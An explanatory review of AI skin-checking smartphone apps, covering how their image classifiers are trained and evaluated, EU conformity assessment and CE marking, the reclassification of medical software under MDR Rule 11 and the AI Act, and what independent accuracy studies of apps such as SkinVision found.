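# Self-declared skin-checking apps and the limits of conformity assessment for AI

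## Skin-checking apps, skin types and what a CE mark certifies

A skin-checking app is a smartphone program that estimates from a photograph whether a mole or other mark on the skin may be cancer. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, cite a count of 235 new dermatology apps between 2014 and 2017. Some only give information or send the picture to a human specialist, while others assess it with a built-in algorithm and return an answer at once. Two of the algorithm-based apps, SkinVision and TeleSkin's skinScan, were available in Europe by 2020 with a CE mark, which a maker puts on a product to state that it meets the European Union's requirements. Under the rules then in force, makers of such apps could apply the mark without an outside body inspecting anything first.

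The apps mostly look for melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Melanoma makes up about 4% of skin cancers but causes up to 75% of skin cancer deaths, because it can spread to the rest of the body.

### From photograph to advice

*An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) describes how SkinVision worked in 2019, when a Dutch health insurer offered it free to 2.2 million adults. Users photographed a mole that worried them. The software checked that the picture was sharp and centred and that the mole stood out from the surrounding skin. An image classifier then rated the photograph low or high risk, and the user saw the result straight away. In the Dutch scheme, dermatologists also looked through all the pictures and could send a further message within 48 hours, telling the user to see a doctor urgently, to see one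 within four weeks, not to worry but to keep an eye on the mole, or to take another photograph.

The apps word their results differently. Freeman and colleagues list "typical" and "atypical" for skinScan, and "not much to worry about" for a low-risk result from SkinVision. Mole Detective, which has since been withdrawn, told low-risk users that they needed no consultation. All the apps carry disclaimers that the result is only a guide, and *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, a test of SkinVision by dermatologists, stresses that the app sorts people by risk and does not diagnose. That is a fair description of the software, but the user still has to decide whether to call a doctor.

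The app can wrongly rate a melanoma as low risk, and a reassured user may then put off seeing a doctor. According to *Statistics at a Glance*, from the American cancer registry programme SEER, five-year survival is 100% for melanomas found while still confined to their original site, 76% for those that have reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% for those that have spread to distant organs. These rates are relative to survival in the general population, which is how a figure can reach 100%. They compare people diagnosed at different stages and do not measure how a given delay affects survival, but the lower survival at later stages is why doctors fear false reassurance more than any other failure of these apps.

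The opposite error, a false alarm, can cause the user worry, an appointment and perhaps a biopsy, and it costs the health system money. In the Dutch scheme, 5.9% of app users had insurance claims for harmless moles and growths within a year, compared with 1.7% of similar people who had not used the app. Smak Gregoor and colleagues put the added cost of care for harmless lesions at €1,843 for each extra cancer or precancer found. Some of the gap in claims probably arises because people already anxious about their skin are more likely to download such an app and see doctors more often anyway.

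A maker can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which "low risk" becomes "high risk". An app that flagged every photograph would never miss a melanoma, but it would be useless. Engineering alone can't determine where to put the cut-off, because that is partly a judgement about how many needless appointments are acceptable for each melanoma caught.

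### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. According to *What is AI?*, a review for dermatologists, researchers have been trying to build one for skin for more than 30 years, but accuracy was limited for most of that time. In older systems, people chose the features, such as a ragged border or uneven colour, and wrote software to measure them. Current systems are convolutional neural networks, which learn the features themselves. They pass small numerical filters across an image in successive layers and turn the result into a score for each category.

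The filters consist of adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To train the network, developers give it a photograph whose diagnosis they already know. The training software compares the network's scores with that diagnosis, called the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for thousands of labelled photographs, going through the set many times. Developers usually start with a network that has already been trained on other images. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes how the team that in 2017 first reported a classifier on a par with dermatologists took a Google network already trained on 1.28 million pictures of general objects and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin.

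For *The Development of a Skin Cancer Classification System for Pigmented Skin Lesions*, a research team gathered 5,846 photographs of two cancers and four kinds of harmless lesion from 3,551 patients. They picked 666 patients at random and set aside one photograph of each as a test set. They marked the position of the lesion in 4,732 photographs of the remaining 2,885 patients and trained the network on those. Splitting the data by patient was necessary because a network trained on one photograph of a mole might recognise the same mole in a second photograph and score well by remembering it. However, both sets came from the same collection, so a good test score is evidence about how the network performs on patients like the ones in that collection.

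The network learns to recognise melanoma from training photographs, not from written rules, so the finished program has no line of code for dark skin or for moles under hair that an engineer could inspect. If few of the photographs showed melanoma on dark skin, the network will have learned little that helps it there, and no error message will reveal the gap. To find out how the classifier behaves, an assessor has to run it on pictures and count how often it is right and wrong.

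### Counting the errors

Measuring an app's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is a way to establish whether each lesion is cancerous. The best standard for skin cancer is histology, in which a pathologist examines the removed lesion under a microscope. Doctors do not remove moles that look harmless, so for those the next best standard is to follow the patient and see whether a cancer appears. Some studies instead use an expert's opinion on whether the lesion needs investigating. Freeman and colleagues consider this weaker evidence because it measures agreement between the app and a dermatologist, and both can be wrong about the same mole.

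Two figures then summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people (or lesions) with the disease that the test flags. Specificity is the share without the disease that the test clears. Freeman and colleagues work through a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults of whom 3% have a melanoma, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, the best that any of their studies had found for high-risk results from SkinVision on pigmented moles. In whole people, that gives:

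| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App result: high risk | 26 | 204 | 230 |
| App result: low risk | 4 | 766 | 770 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The first column gives the sensitivity (26 of 30) and the second gives the specificity (766 of 970). The rows show what a user is more likely to want to know, which is how often each result is right. Of the 230 people with a high-risk result, about one in nine has a melanoma. Of the 770 with a low-risk result, four have a melanoma and may not see a doctor. The table has no cell for photographs that the app fails to assess, so a study that drops them can report better figures than the app's users would get.

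Each figure is an average over whoever was in the test, and people differ in skin colour. Dermatologists usually record skin colour by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to help choose doses of ultraviolet light for treatment. The first version had four types and covered only white skin; types V and VI came later. The scale describes how skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which hardly ever burns, so it is only a rough stand-in for colour.

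### Conformity assessment

Many kinds of product cannot legally be sold until somebody shows that they meet certain requirements. The general term for this is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) uses nearly the same words.

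Conformity assessment begins with requirements, which may be as exact as a maximum temperature or as general as "safe when used as intended". An assessor gathers evidence by testing samples, inspecting the product or auditing the factory. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. If it is, a statement of conformity follows, often as a mark on the product. The checks are then repeated so that the statement stays true, which is called surveillance. If the product stops meeting the requirements, whoever issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it.

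The maker can do the assessment itself, and ISO/IEC call the resulting statement a declaration. The assessment is still the maker's own if a hired consultant carries it out under the maker's control. A customer or someone acting for users, such as a health insurer deciding whether to pay for an app, can also do the assessment. The third possible assessor is an independent body with no stake as supplier or user, and ISO/IEC use the term certification only in this case. Below, self-declaration means conformity assessment by the maker alone, with no outside body checking the file before sale.

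In the EU, the outside assessor is a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before they go on sale. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 for medical devices. Notified bodies are not regulators, and no regulator approves a device before sale. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) explains in *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* that EU law sorts devices into four risk classes by intended purpose and inherent risk. The class determines how much a notified body has to check. Software can be a medical device under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. SkinVision was in class I, the lowest, at the time of the Dutch scheme.

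### What the CE mark asserts

A maker that puts the letters CE on a product declares, on its sole responsibility, that the product meets all the EU requirements that apply to it and has gone through the right assessment procedure. The maker bears this responsibility whether or not a notified body took part. No central EU office grants permission to use the mark, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance for businesses. The European Commission's handbook on product rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), calls the mark a "key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. A four-digit number beside the letters identifies a notified body. The letters alone usually mean that the maker did the assessment, although for some products a notified body may have examined the design but played no part in production.

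The CE mark still has legal force. Countries in the European Economic Area may not restrict the sale of a CE-marked product unless they have evidence that it fails the requirements, so the authorities have to find any fault.

A CE mark on a skin-checking app refers to the product as it was when it went on the market, so it does not guarantee anything about later versions. The mark also includes no figures, so users cannot learn from it how sensitive the app is or whose skin the maker tested it on. EU law treats construction products differently. According to the Commission's handbook, the CE mark on those products indicates a level of performance rather than conformity in the strict sense.

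### Identical units and different users

ISO/IEC trace their vocabulary to the certification of traditional manufactured goods, and it suits those goods well. A factory makes thousands of electric kettles to one design, and an assessor who tests a few can draw conclusions about the rest, as long as they are alike. EU procedures make this condition explicit. Where a notified body checks products by statistical sampling, the manufacturer must present them in "homogeneous lots" and run its factory so that each lot is uniform. A kettle that passes in one country will also boil water safely in another, whoever uses it.

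Every phone with the same version of an app runs the same weights, so an assessor would learn nothing from sampling copies. But the skin, the mole, the camera and the lighting all vary. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of every 100 melanomas on pale skin and 60 of every 100 on dark skin. Its overall sensitivity could be anywhere between 60% and 90%, depending on whom the testers recruited, and neither group of users could learn its own figure from the average.

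The safety of ordinary products also depends on who uses them. A ladder that is safe for one person may break under someone heavier, but its maker can calculate the load it will bear and print the limit on the side, and buyers know roughly what they weigh. The maker of a classifier has no design rule for calculating such limits. It has to find them by testing on many kinds of people, and it will miss any limits it did not think to look for.

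ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. "This app flagged 88% of the melanomas in our test" is a claim to verify, whereas "This app will catch melanomas among the people who download it" is a claim to validate. Evidence for the first can be mistaken for evidence for the second.

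Skin-checking apps are thus a test of conformity assessment, whose parts are the stated purpose, the risk class, the declaration, the evidence, monitoring after sale, control over changes and outside review. Which of these parts still work when a product's accuracy depends on who is using it? And which could be used to certify general-purpose models, meaning AI models that can do many tasks and weren't built for one stated use?

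## How the stated purpose and risk class let makers certify themselves

The maker of a skin-checking app writes the statement that determines whether anyone outside the company examines the app before sale. This statement, called the intended purpose, is the use the maker gives for the app in its labels, instructions and advertising. It determines the app's risk class, which in turn determines whether a notified body must review the file. Until 2021, this process put apps that judge moles in class I, where makers could certify the apps themselves. The EU has since tightened the rule for software, but it let older apps stay on sale under their old declarations, and it is now rewriting the rule again.

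### From purpose to risk class

The intended purpose determines whether a product is a medical device. An app that stores dated photographs of a user's moles and makes no claims about disease can stay outside device law, while an app that claims to detect or predict skin cancer is a device. The purpose also determines a device's risk class. An annex to the Medical Device Regulation contains numbered classification rules and instructions for applying them. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, cites two of these instructions, one that makes the maker's intended purpose decisive and one that applies the highest resulting class when several rules or parts of a rule fit the same product.

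The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes class I as low risk, class IIa as low to medium, class IIb as medium to high and class III as high. Makers certify themselves only in class I, and from class IIa upwards every maker needs a notified body. Even in class I, a notified body checks some aspects of devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. The class also affects how many of a maker's technical files the notified body samples and how often the maker reports on safety. In class III the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation, a study of the device on people.

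The basic safety and performance requirements apply in every class, so a class I app has to be safe and do what its maker claims, just as a class III app does. Under self-declaration, the maker checks that the app meets those requirements, rather than an outside body.

This arrangement suits products whose risks follow from their use, such as pacemakers, which need more scrutiny than walking sticks. A skin classifier's risk class can reflect how dangerous the disease is and what people do with the answer, but not how often the answer is wrong or for whom. An app that misses one melanoma in 20 and an app that misses ten in 20 fall in the same class if their makers state the same purpose. A purpose such as "assessing moles in adults" also covers adults of every skin colour, whatever the maker's test photographs contained, and no step in classification compares the photographs with the purpose.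 Somebody has to read the evidence to make that comparison, and in class I only people who work for the maker are obliged to read it.

### The class I file under the old directive

The 1993 Medical Device Directive governed most devices until 26 May 2021. It treated stand-alone software as an "active" device, meaning one that needs a power source. Active devices for diagnosis went into class IIa if they supplied energy that the body absorbs, imaged radioactive drugs inside the body, or allowed direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital processes such as heartbeat and breathing. A phone that photographs a mole in ordinary light does none of these things. All other active devices went into class I, so a melanoma-checking app belonged there regardless of how dangerous the disease is.

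The maker then had four things to do:

1. Compile a technical file with a description of the product and its intended use, the design, a risk analysis, a list of the standards it had followed, test results, a clinical evaluation, and the label and instructions.
2. Sign a declaration that the product met the directive's requirements, and put the CE mark on it.
3. Register with the authority in its home country, giving its business address and a description of the device.
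4. Keep the file for at least five years after making the last product, review experience with the product in use, and report serious incidents.

The clinical evaluation was the part of the file most likely to expose a weak classifier. The maker could base it on its own studies, published studies of an equivalent device, or both. The directive set no minimum sensitivity or number of melanomas and did not require separate results for each skin type. A maker with one small study of pale-skinned patients at a specialist clinic could therefore sign the declaration of conformity in good faith.

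No outsider had to read any of this before sale. The authority received the address and the description, but not the file. It could demand the file later and act against an unsafe product, but doctors and users had no right to see the evidence. An official could learn from the registration that a mole-checking app existed, but not how well it worked.

### SkinVision, skinScan and DermAssist

SkinVision, from a Dutch company, and skinScan, from the Danish company TeleSkin, were both still in class I in 2020, when Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such apps. Class I was the natural choice under the directive, so the makers had not exploited a loophole, and a more cautious company would have chosen the same class.

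Google took the same route with DermAssist, which already had a class I CE mark when Google announced it on 18 May 2021. The user took three photographs of a skin, hair or nail problem and answered questions about skin type, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted. The software compared the case with 288 conditions and returned a list of possible matches. Google said the tool was not meant to provide a diagnosis or replace medical advice. The US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated it, and Google did not offer it in the United States.

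The Medical Device Regulation took effect eight days after that announcement. If Google had first declared the tool under the new rules, a notified body would almost certainly have had to assess it. Critics soon pointed out how few people with dark skin were in the training data, but the class I route had no outside review where this would have come up before Google applied the CE mark.

Google later put DermAssist into limited release for further market testing. In June 2023 it also added skin conditions to Google Lens, its image search tool, where a photograph of a rash or mole brings up similar-looking pictures. The two products do much the same thing for a worried user, but Google declared DermAssist as a medical device and presented the Lens feature as a way to inform a web search, again adding that the results were not a diagnosis.

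### What "not a diagnosis" does

Under the directive, these apps hardly needed disclaimers to stay in class I. Even an app that openly claimed to diagnose melanoma would have been in class I, because it would have supplied no energy to the body and monitored no vital process.

The disclaimer instead limited what the maker had to prove, because the directive required a device to achieve the performance that its maker intended. A company that promised to "indicate risk" needed less evidence than one that promised to find melanomas. It could also answer a complaint about a missed cancer by pointing out that it had told the user to see a doctor.

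The rules limit this on paper, because advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so a line in the terms of use should not cancel a promise on the download page. But in class I, nobody outside the company had to compare the two before sale. The disclaimer also does little for users who have just seen a low-risk rating, because they opened the app to get a rating and it may reassure them despite the small print.

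### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation is the EU's first classification rule written specifically for software. As quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, it puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All other software is in class I, except software covered by a separate provision on monitoring the body.

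The disclaimer loses most of its effect here, because the rule covers any app that provides information someone uses in a diagnostic decision, even if the app itself diagnoses nothing. Deciding whether to have a doctor examine a mole is surely part of such a decision. The risk class now also depends on the danger of the disease. A false alarm can lead to a biopsy, which is enough for class IIb. A missed melanoma can kill, which points to class III, and the higher class applies.

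In practice the rule is less strict than its wording suggests. In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the national authorities sit, published guidance that combines two scales from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). One scale rates the patient's situation as critical, serious or non-serious. The other separates software that diagnoses or treats from software that "drives" clinical management and software that only "informs" it. According to the forum's definitions, which COCIR reproduces, driving includes sorting patients by urgency and spotting early signs of disease, while informing should not trigger any immediate or near-term action.

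An app that rates a mole as high risk and tells the user to see a doctor drives clinical management under these definitions. Melanoma is at least a serious condition, and the forum's framework treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support. The app therefore falls in class IIb. It would be in class IIa if its maker persuaded a notified body that it only informs, and in class III if the maker claimed that it diagnoses. All three classes require outside review. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a commentary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, concludes that the present rule leaves virtually no medical software in class I.

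### Older declarations remain valid until the end of 2028

The new class does not yet apply to every app. The Regulation dates from 2017 and was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Its transition period originally covered devices with a certificate from a notified body, which self-declared apps did not have. A correction in December 2019 gave self-declared devices that were moving up a class until May 2024 to comply. In 2023 the EU extended the period again.

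Under the Commission's proposal, the transition ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the class. The earlier date applies to high-risk devices that already held certificates. Devices that needed no notified body under the directive but need one now have until 31 December 2028, whatever their new class, so an app that ought to be in class III has as long as one that ought to be in class IIa.

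To qualify for the extension, the maker must have signed the old declaration before 26 May 2021 and must not have made significant changes to the design or intended purpose since. It also had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. A maker that met these deadlines can sell an app for more than seven and a half years under the new Regulation before any outsider finishes reviewing it. The ban on significant changes means that a company may lose the extension if it retrains its classifier to work better on dark skin, but not if it leaves the weakness alone.

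### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules, including a new Rule 11. It estimated that the measures together would save more than €3 billion a year. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes simplifications with no viable alternative. Of the 427 submissions to its call for evidence, 199 came from companies, 61 from business associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission therefore probably heard most about the difficulties of businesses, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

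The new text puts software in class I unless an exception applies. Class III covers software for a disease in a critical situation, where death or irreversible harm is possible. Class IIb covers software for a disease in a serious situation, where serious harm or surgery is possible, and software that drives clinical management in a critical situation. Class IIa covers software for a disease in a non-serious situation, software that drives management in a serious situation, and software that informs management in a critical or serious one.

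Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this. deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, a blog post by a compliance training firm, predicts that the vast majority of medical software will return to class I and self-declaration. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, a legal commentary, says more cautiously that the wording is intended to let more software into class I. COCIR concludes that class I "appears not possible" under the proposed text. If even software for a non-serious situation is in class IIa, it is hard to see what software would fall into class I by default.

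According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a Commission official said the aim was to follow the IMDRF's risk categories and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. The official added that a risk matrix is hard to put into legal prose, which helps explain the confusion. The matrix below is reconstructed from that prose, assuming that the mention of non-serious situations refers only to software that diagnoses or treats.

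| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I (now IIa) | I (now IIa) |

The present guidance gives the same class in seven of the nine cells. The two mildest combinations would change class, though not on COCIR's literal reading. Neither reading would return most diagnostic software to self-declaration, unless most of it concerns trivial conditions.

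The melanoma-checking app from the last few pages, which rates a mole and tells users with a high-risk result to see a doctor, comes out like this:

| Law | What decides the class | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, until May 2021 | No energy supplied, no vital process monitored | I | No |
| Present Rule 11 | A wrong decision can cause death | III on the wording, IIb under the guidance | Yes |
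| Proposed Rule 11 | Critical situation, output drives management | III on the wording, IIb if read as a matrix | Yes |

As worded, the proposed rule puts this app in class III because the rule's parts overlap. An app that drives management in a critical situation also counts as an app for a critical situation, and the highest class applies. Those who say that little would change are therefore right about this app.

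Makers could still return to class I by changing the intended purpose. COCIR objects that makers could write "inform" instead of "drive", so software with the same function could end up in different classes. Writing "inform" would put a melanoma app in class IIa rather than IIb. A bolder maker could name different conditions. Suppose a company offers its app for acne, eczema and "common skin marks", leaves cancer out of the stated purpose, and describes the output as information. Under the matrix reading, it could claim class I. People would still photograph suspicious moles, and the app would have to return an answer. If an older self-declared app dropped back to class I this way before the end of 2028, it might never face outside review.

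The proposed rule also covers only software whose output "confers a clinical benefit". COCIR thinks this phrase pulls in accessories that other rules already cover. Conversely, a maker might argue that its app confers no clinical benefit and so escapes the rule, but that would conflict with the clinical evaluation in its own file, which is supposed to demonstrate a benefit.

### A lower class can also switch off the AI Act

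The device class also determines whether a mole app counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest product requirements on high-risk systems. The definition of an AI system in MDCG (2025), guidance on how the Act applies to devices, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, so it easily includes a trained skin classifier. But an AI system that is a medical device is high-risk under the Act's product route only if device law requires a third party to assess it. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not skin checks at home.

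Makers of high-risk systems have to use training and test data that sufficiently represent the people they intend the system to be used on. They also have to document its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The data requirement addresses the weakness of skin classifiers more directly than anything in the old class I file. But the single decision to put an app in class I removes both that requirement and the notified body that would check compliance, so our imaginary app for "common skin marks" would have neither safeguard.

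These requirements are not yet in force for devices. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Gleiss Lutz noted in its commentary that the agreement still had to be formally adopted. The Act also largely exempts systems already on sale when its requirements start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

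The May agreement kept medical devices in Section A of the Act's first annex, where the high-risk requirements apply directly. According to Medical Device Network, Parliament had voted by a large majority on 26 March to move devices to Section B, where AI requirements bind makers only after the EU writes them into the product law. An expert the outlet interviewed welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Commission's device proposal includes the same move, so it could still happen. If it does, even a class III melanoma app would be outside the direct reach of the Act's data requirements, and its maker's duties would depend on what the Commission later adds to device law.

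### Who wants what, and where the reform stands

COCIR wants to replace the distinction between driving and informing with the question of whether a health professional oversees the output. Under its main text, an app that lay people use to check for melanoma would be in class III without such oversight and in class IIa with it. This is a better test than the choice of a verb, because an assessor can check whether a doctor sees the result and can overrule it. But some cases are still open to dispute. In the Dutch SkinVision scheme, dermatologists reviewed the pictures, but users had already seen the algorithm's rating. COCIR's definition requires oversight to be real and timely, yet it also allows for a professional who only monitors performance over time, for example on a dashboard. The scheme could therefore be in class IIa or class III, depending on which part of the definition an assessor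 emphasizes.

COCIR would prefer to have no class III for stand-alone software, which would put the unsupervised melanoma app in class IIb. It argues that a clinical investigation is often a poor fit for diagnostic software and that a good study of existing records can be stronger evidence. That may be true of software that reads hospital scans, but stored clinic photographs cannot show how an app performs when a worried person photographs their own back with a phone. COCIR also found only three class III software products in the EU's device database, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. The count may have missed some, because registration did not become compulsory until the end of May 2026, after COCIR's paper came out.

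Other groups have concentrated on the wider reform. *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), from the device industry's main trade association, MedTech Europe, lists simplification first among the things it strongly supports. The European doctors' body CPME (2026) wants to keep the AI Act's current regime for medical devices, noting that it already includes simplifications for them, and prefers more guidance for industry to new frameworks. Team-NB (2026), which represents notified bodies, devotes a chapter of its response to safety concerns. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Neither device companies nor notified bodies are neutral judges of how much checking is enough, because checking costs the companies money and earns the notified bodies fees. CPME's doctors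 neither sell devices nor charge for assessing them, which gives their objection on the AI Act some extra weight.

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, reports that member states broadly welcomed the proposal. Several supported limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, but several were uneasy about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the same day, again warns of fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements, and suggests lighter checks only for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would reward good companies, but a maker's record with one product is weak evidence of how a newly trained classifier will perform on people it has not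 been tested on.

Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the revisions on 3 December. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes that version as largely the same as the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a final text with the Council. Until a new law takes effect, the current Rule 11 applies to new apps, and class I declarations made under the directive still cover older apps that meet the transition conditions.

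## What independent tests of the apps found

No outsider had to examine a class I app before sale, so most of the public evidence on these apps comes from researchers who tested them later. The apps mostly performed poorly in these tests. The results vary widely, even between studies of the same app, and both the best and the worst figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Ten apps in 2026

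The newest test appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. A team led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University tested ten apps available in April of that year on lesions from 193 patients, using two photographs from each patient. Of the lesions, 110 were harmless and 83 were cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas. The targets were 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

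No app met the targets for both sensitivity and specificity. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1, that sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%. This means the least sensitive app flagged 35 of the 83 cancers and precancers, and the most sensitive flagged 80. One app reached the specificity target. Two reached the sensitivity target, but by flagging nearly everything.

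The spread was even wider for melanoma. Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but they also flagged at least 94 of the 110 harmless lesions (a specificity of at most 15%). Another app missed all 20. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who took no part in the study, called that "incredibly scary" in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

Testing an app on 20 melanomas can show that it is unsafe, but 20 is too few to show that it is safe. An app that catches one melanoma in five would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time, so the app that found none is almost certainly very bad. But an app that catches 90% of melanomas would find all 20 about one time in eight, so a perfect score doesn't prove that an app catches more than 90%.

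Adding an app's sensitivity and specificity gives a quick measure of its performance. An app that ignored the photograph and flagged 70% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 30%. Any random rule gives a total of about 100%, so only the excess over 100% reflects an ability to distinguish melanomas from other lesions. The two apps that caught every melanoma total at most 115%, little better than the 100% that would come from advising every user to see a doctor.

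### The 2020 review and its correction

Results like these go back more than a decade. In a 2013 *JAMA Dermatology* test described in Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer smartphone apps not accurate for melanoma detection*, three of four apps classed at least 30% of melanomas as "unconcerning". Freeman and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2019 for their *BMJ* review and found nine studies of six named apps that met their criteria. Six studies, covering 725 lesions, compared the apps with a diagnosis, which was made by histology for at least some of the lesions. The other three, covering 407 lesions, compared the apps with an expert's advice on what to do next.

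SkinVision had the best results. The review's summary gives it a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. The 80% comes from a single Dutch study, by Thissen and colleagues in 2017, in which a revised version of the app flagged 28 of 35 cancers and precancers. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between 63% and 92%. The summary's figures look like an average because the same sentence mentions three studies with 267 lesions, but Freeman and colleagues did not pool the studies because they were too few and too weak.

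The app did worse when researchers compared it with experts' advice. In one study, dermatologists wanted to investigate eight lesions, and the app rated two of them high-risk. In another, it rated six of the nine such lesions high-risk.

Freeman and colleagues expected the apps to perform worse for real users than in the published studies. Users did not take the photographs in any of the nine studies. Researchers took them in seven, and the other two used stored clinic images. Clinicians chose which moles to test in five studies, and patients chose in only two. A clinician works in good light, with one phone and a standard procedure, and knows which mole needs attention, whereas a user at home may photograph the wrong one.

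Most of the studies also left out photographs that the app could not assess. In the worst case, the app failed on 90 of 199 lesions (45%), even after up to five attempts at each. It flagged six of the nine suspicious lesions among the remaining 109, a sensitivity of 67%. If suspicious lesions were equally common among the 90 excluded, there would have been about seven more, and the app would have flagged six of 16. A failed photograph is less dangerous than a false all-clear because the user knows there is no answer, but someone who gives up after five attempts has gained nothing from the app.

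In a 2015 German study of the original SkinVision, Maier and colleagues took at least three photographs of each mole and excluded 31 moles for which the app's ratings conflicted. This made the app look more consistent than it was. A user who takes only one photograph cannot know whether a second would get a different rating.

None of the studies followed up the lesions that doctors had left in place. Thissen and colleagues had histology for only 38% of the lesions in their study and relied on a dermatologist's judgement for the rest, so a melanoma that both the dermatologist and the app missed would have counted as a correct result.

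The *BMJ* corrected the review 15 days after publishing it. The original version said that TeleSkin's CE-marked skinScan had missed all five melanomas in a 2014 test of 15 lesions, but the app tested was SkinScan, a predecessor of SkinVision. News outlets repeated the error, including DocWire News in *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. In the correction, Freeman and colleagues state that they had found no published peer-reviewed study of TeleSkin's app.

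The correction means the bad result no longer counts against skinScan, but that should give its users little reassurance. Five melanomas are very weak evidence about any app, and skinScan turned out to have even less published evidence. It carried the same CE mark as SkinVision, which researchers had tested.

### Three later studies of SkinVision

Udrea, Mitra and colleagues, in *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions* (2019), reported much better results for a new version of SkinVision. Its developers had trained it on 131,873 photographs from 31,449 users, with risk ratings from dermatologists. In the test, its sensitivity was 95.1% on 285 cancers and precancers, and its specificity was 78.3% on about 6,000 lesions that appeared harmless. DigitalHealth.London, a programme supporting health technology companies, including SkinVision, announced the result under the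 headline *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer*.

Freeman and colleagues doubted the 95.1% figure because 90 of the 285 cancers were melanomas in people who had used the app, received a high or moderate rating and later uploaded their histology results. This group excluded melanomas that the app had rated low risk, so it probably contained the easier cases. But this flaw can't have raised the figure much. The new version flagged 271 of the 285 cancers, so even if it flagged all 90 in this group, it caught at least 181 of the other 195, or 93%.

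Those 195 are a bigger problem. They came from earlier studies in which experts photographed patients at clinics, so they are weak evidence of how the app performs on photographs taken at home. Thissen and colleagues' study supplied 155 of them, but its test set contained only 35 cancers and precancers, so at least 120 must have come from the rest of its material. The company may have used some of that material to adjust an earlier version of the app. If any of those adjustments carried over to the new version, it was tested partly on cases that had been used to develop it.

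The specificity has a different weakness. For the 6,000 apparently harmless lesions, the reference standard was a dermatologist's opinion of a single photograph, with no histology, examination in person or follow-up. The app was also trained on dermatologists' opinions of photographs, so its specificity partly measures how well it matches their judgement, including on any melanomas they tend to miss. The study was not fully independent either, because two of Udrea's co-authors, Mitra and Costea, were SkinVision employees.

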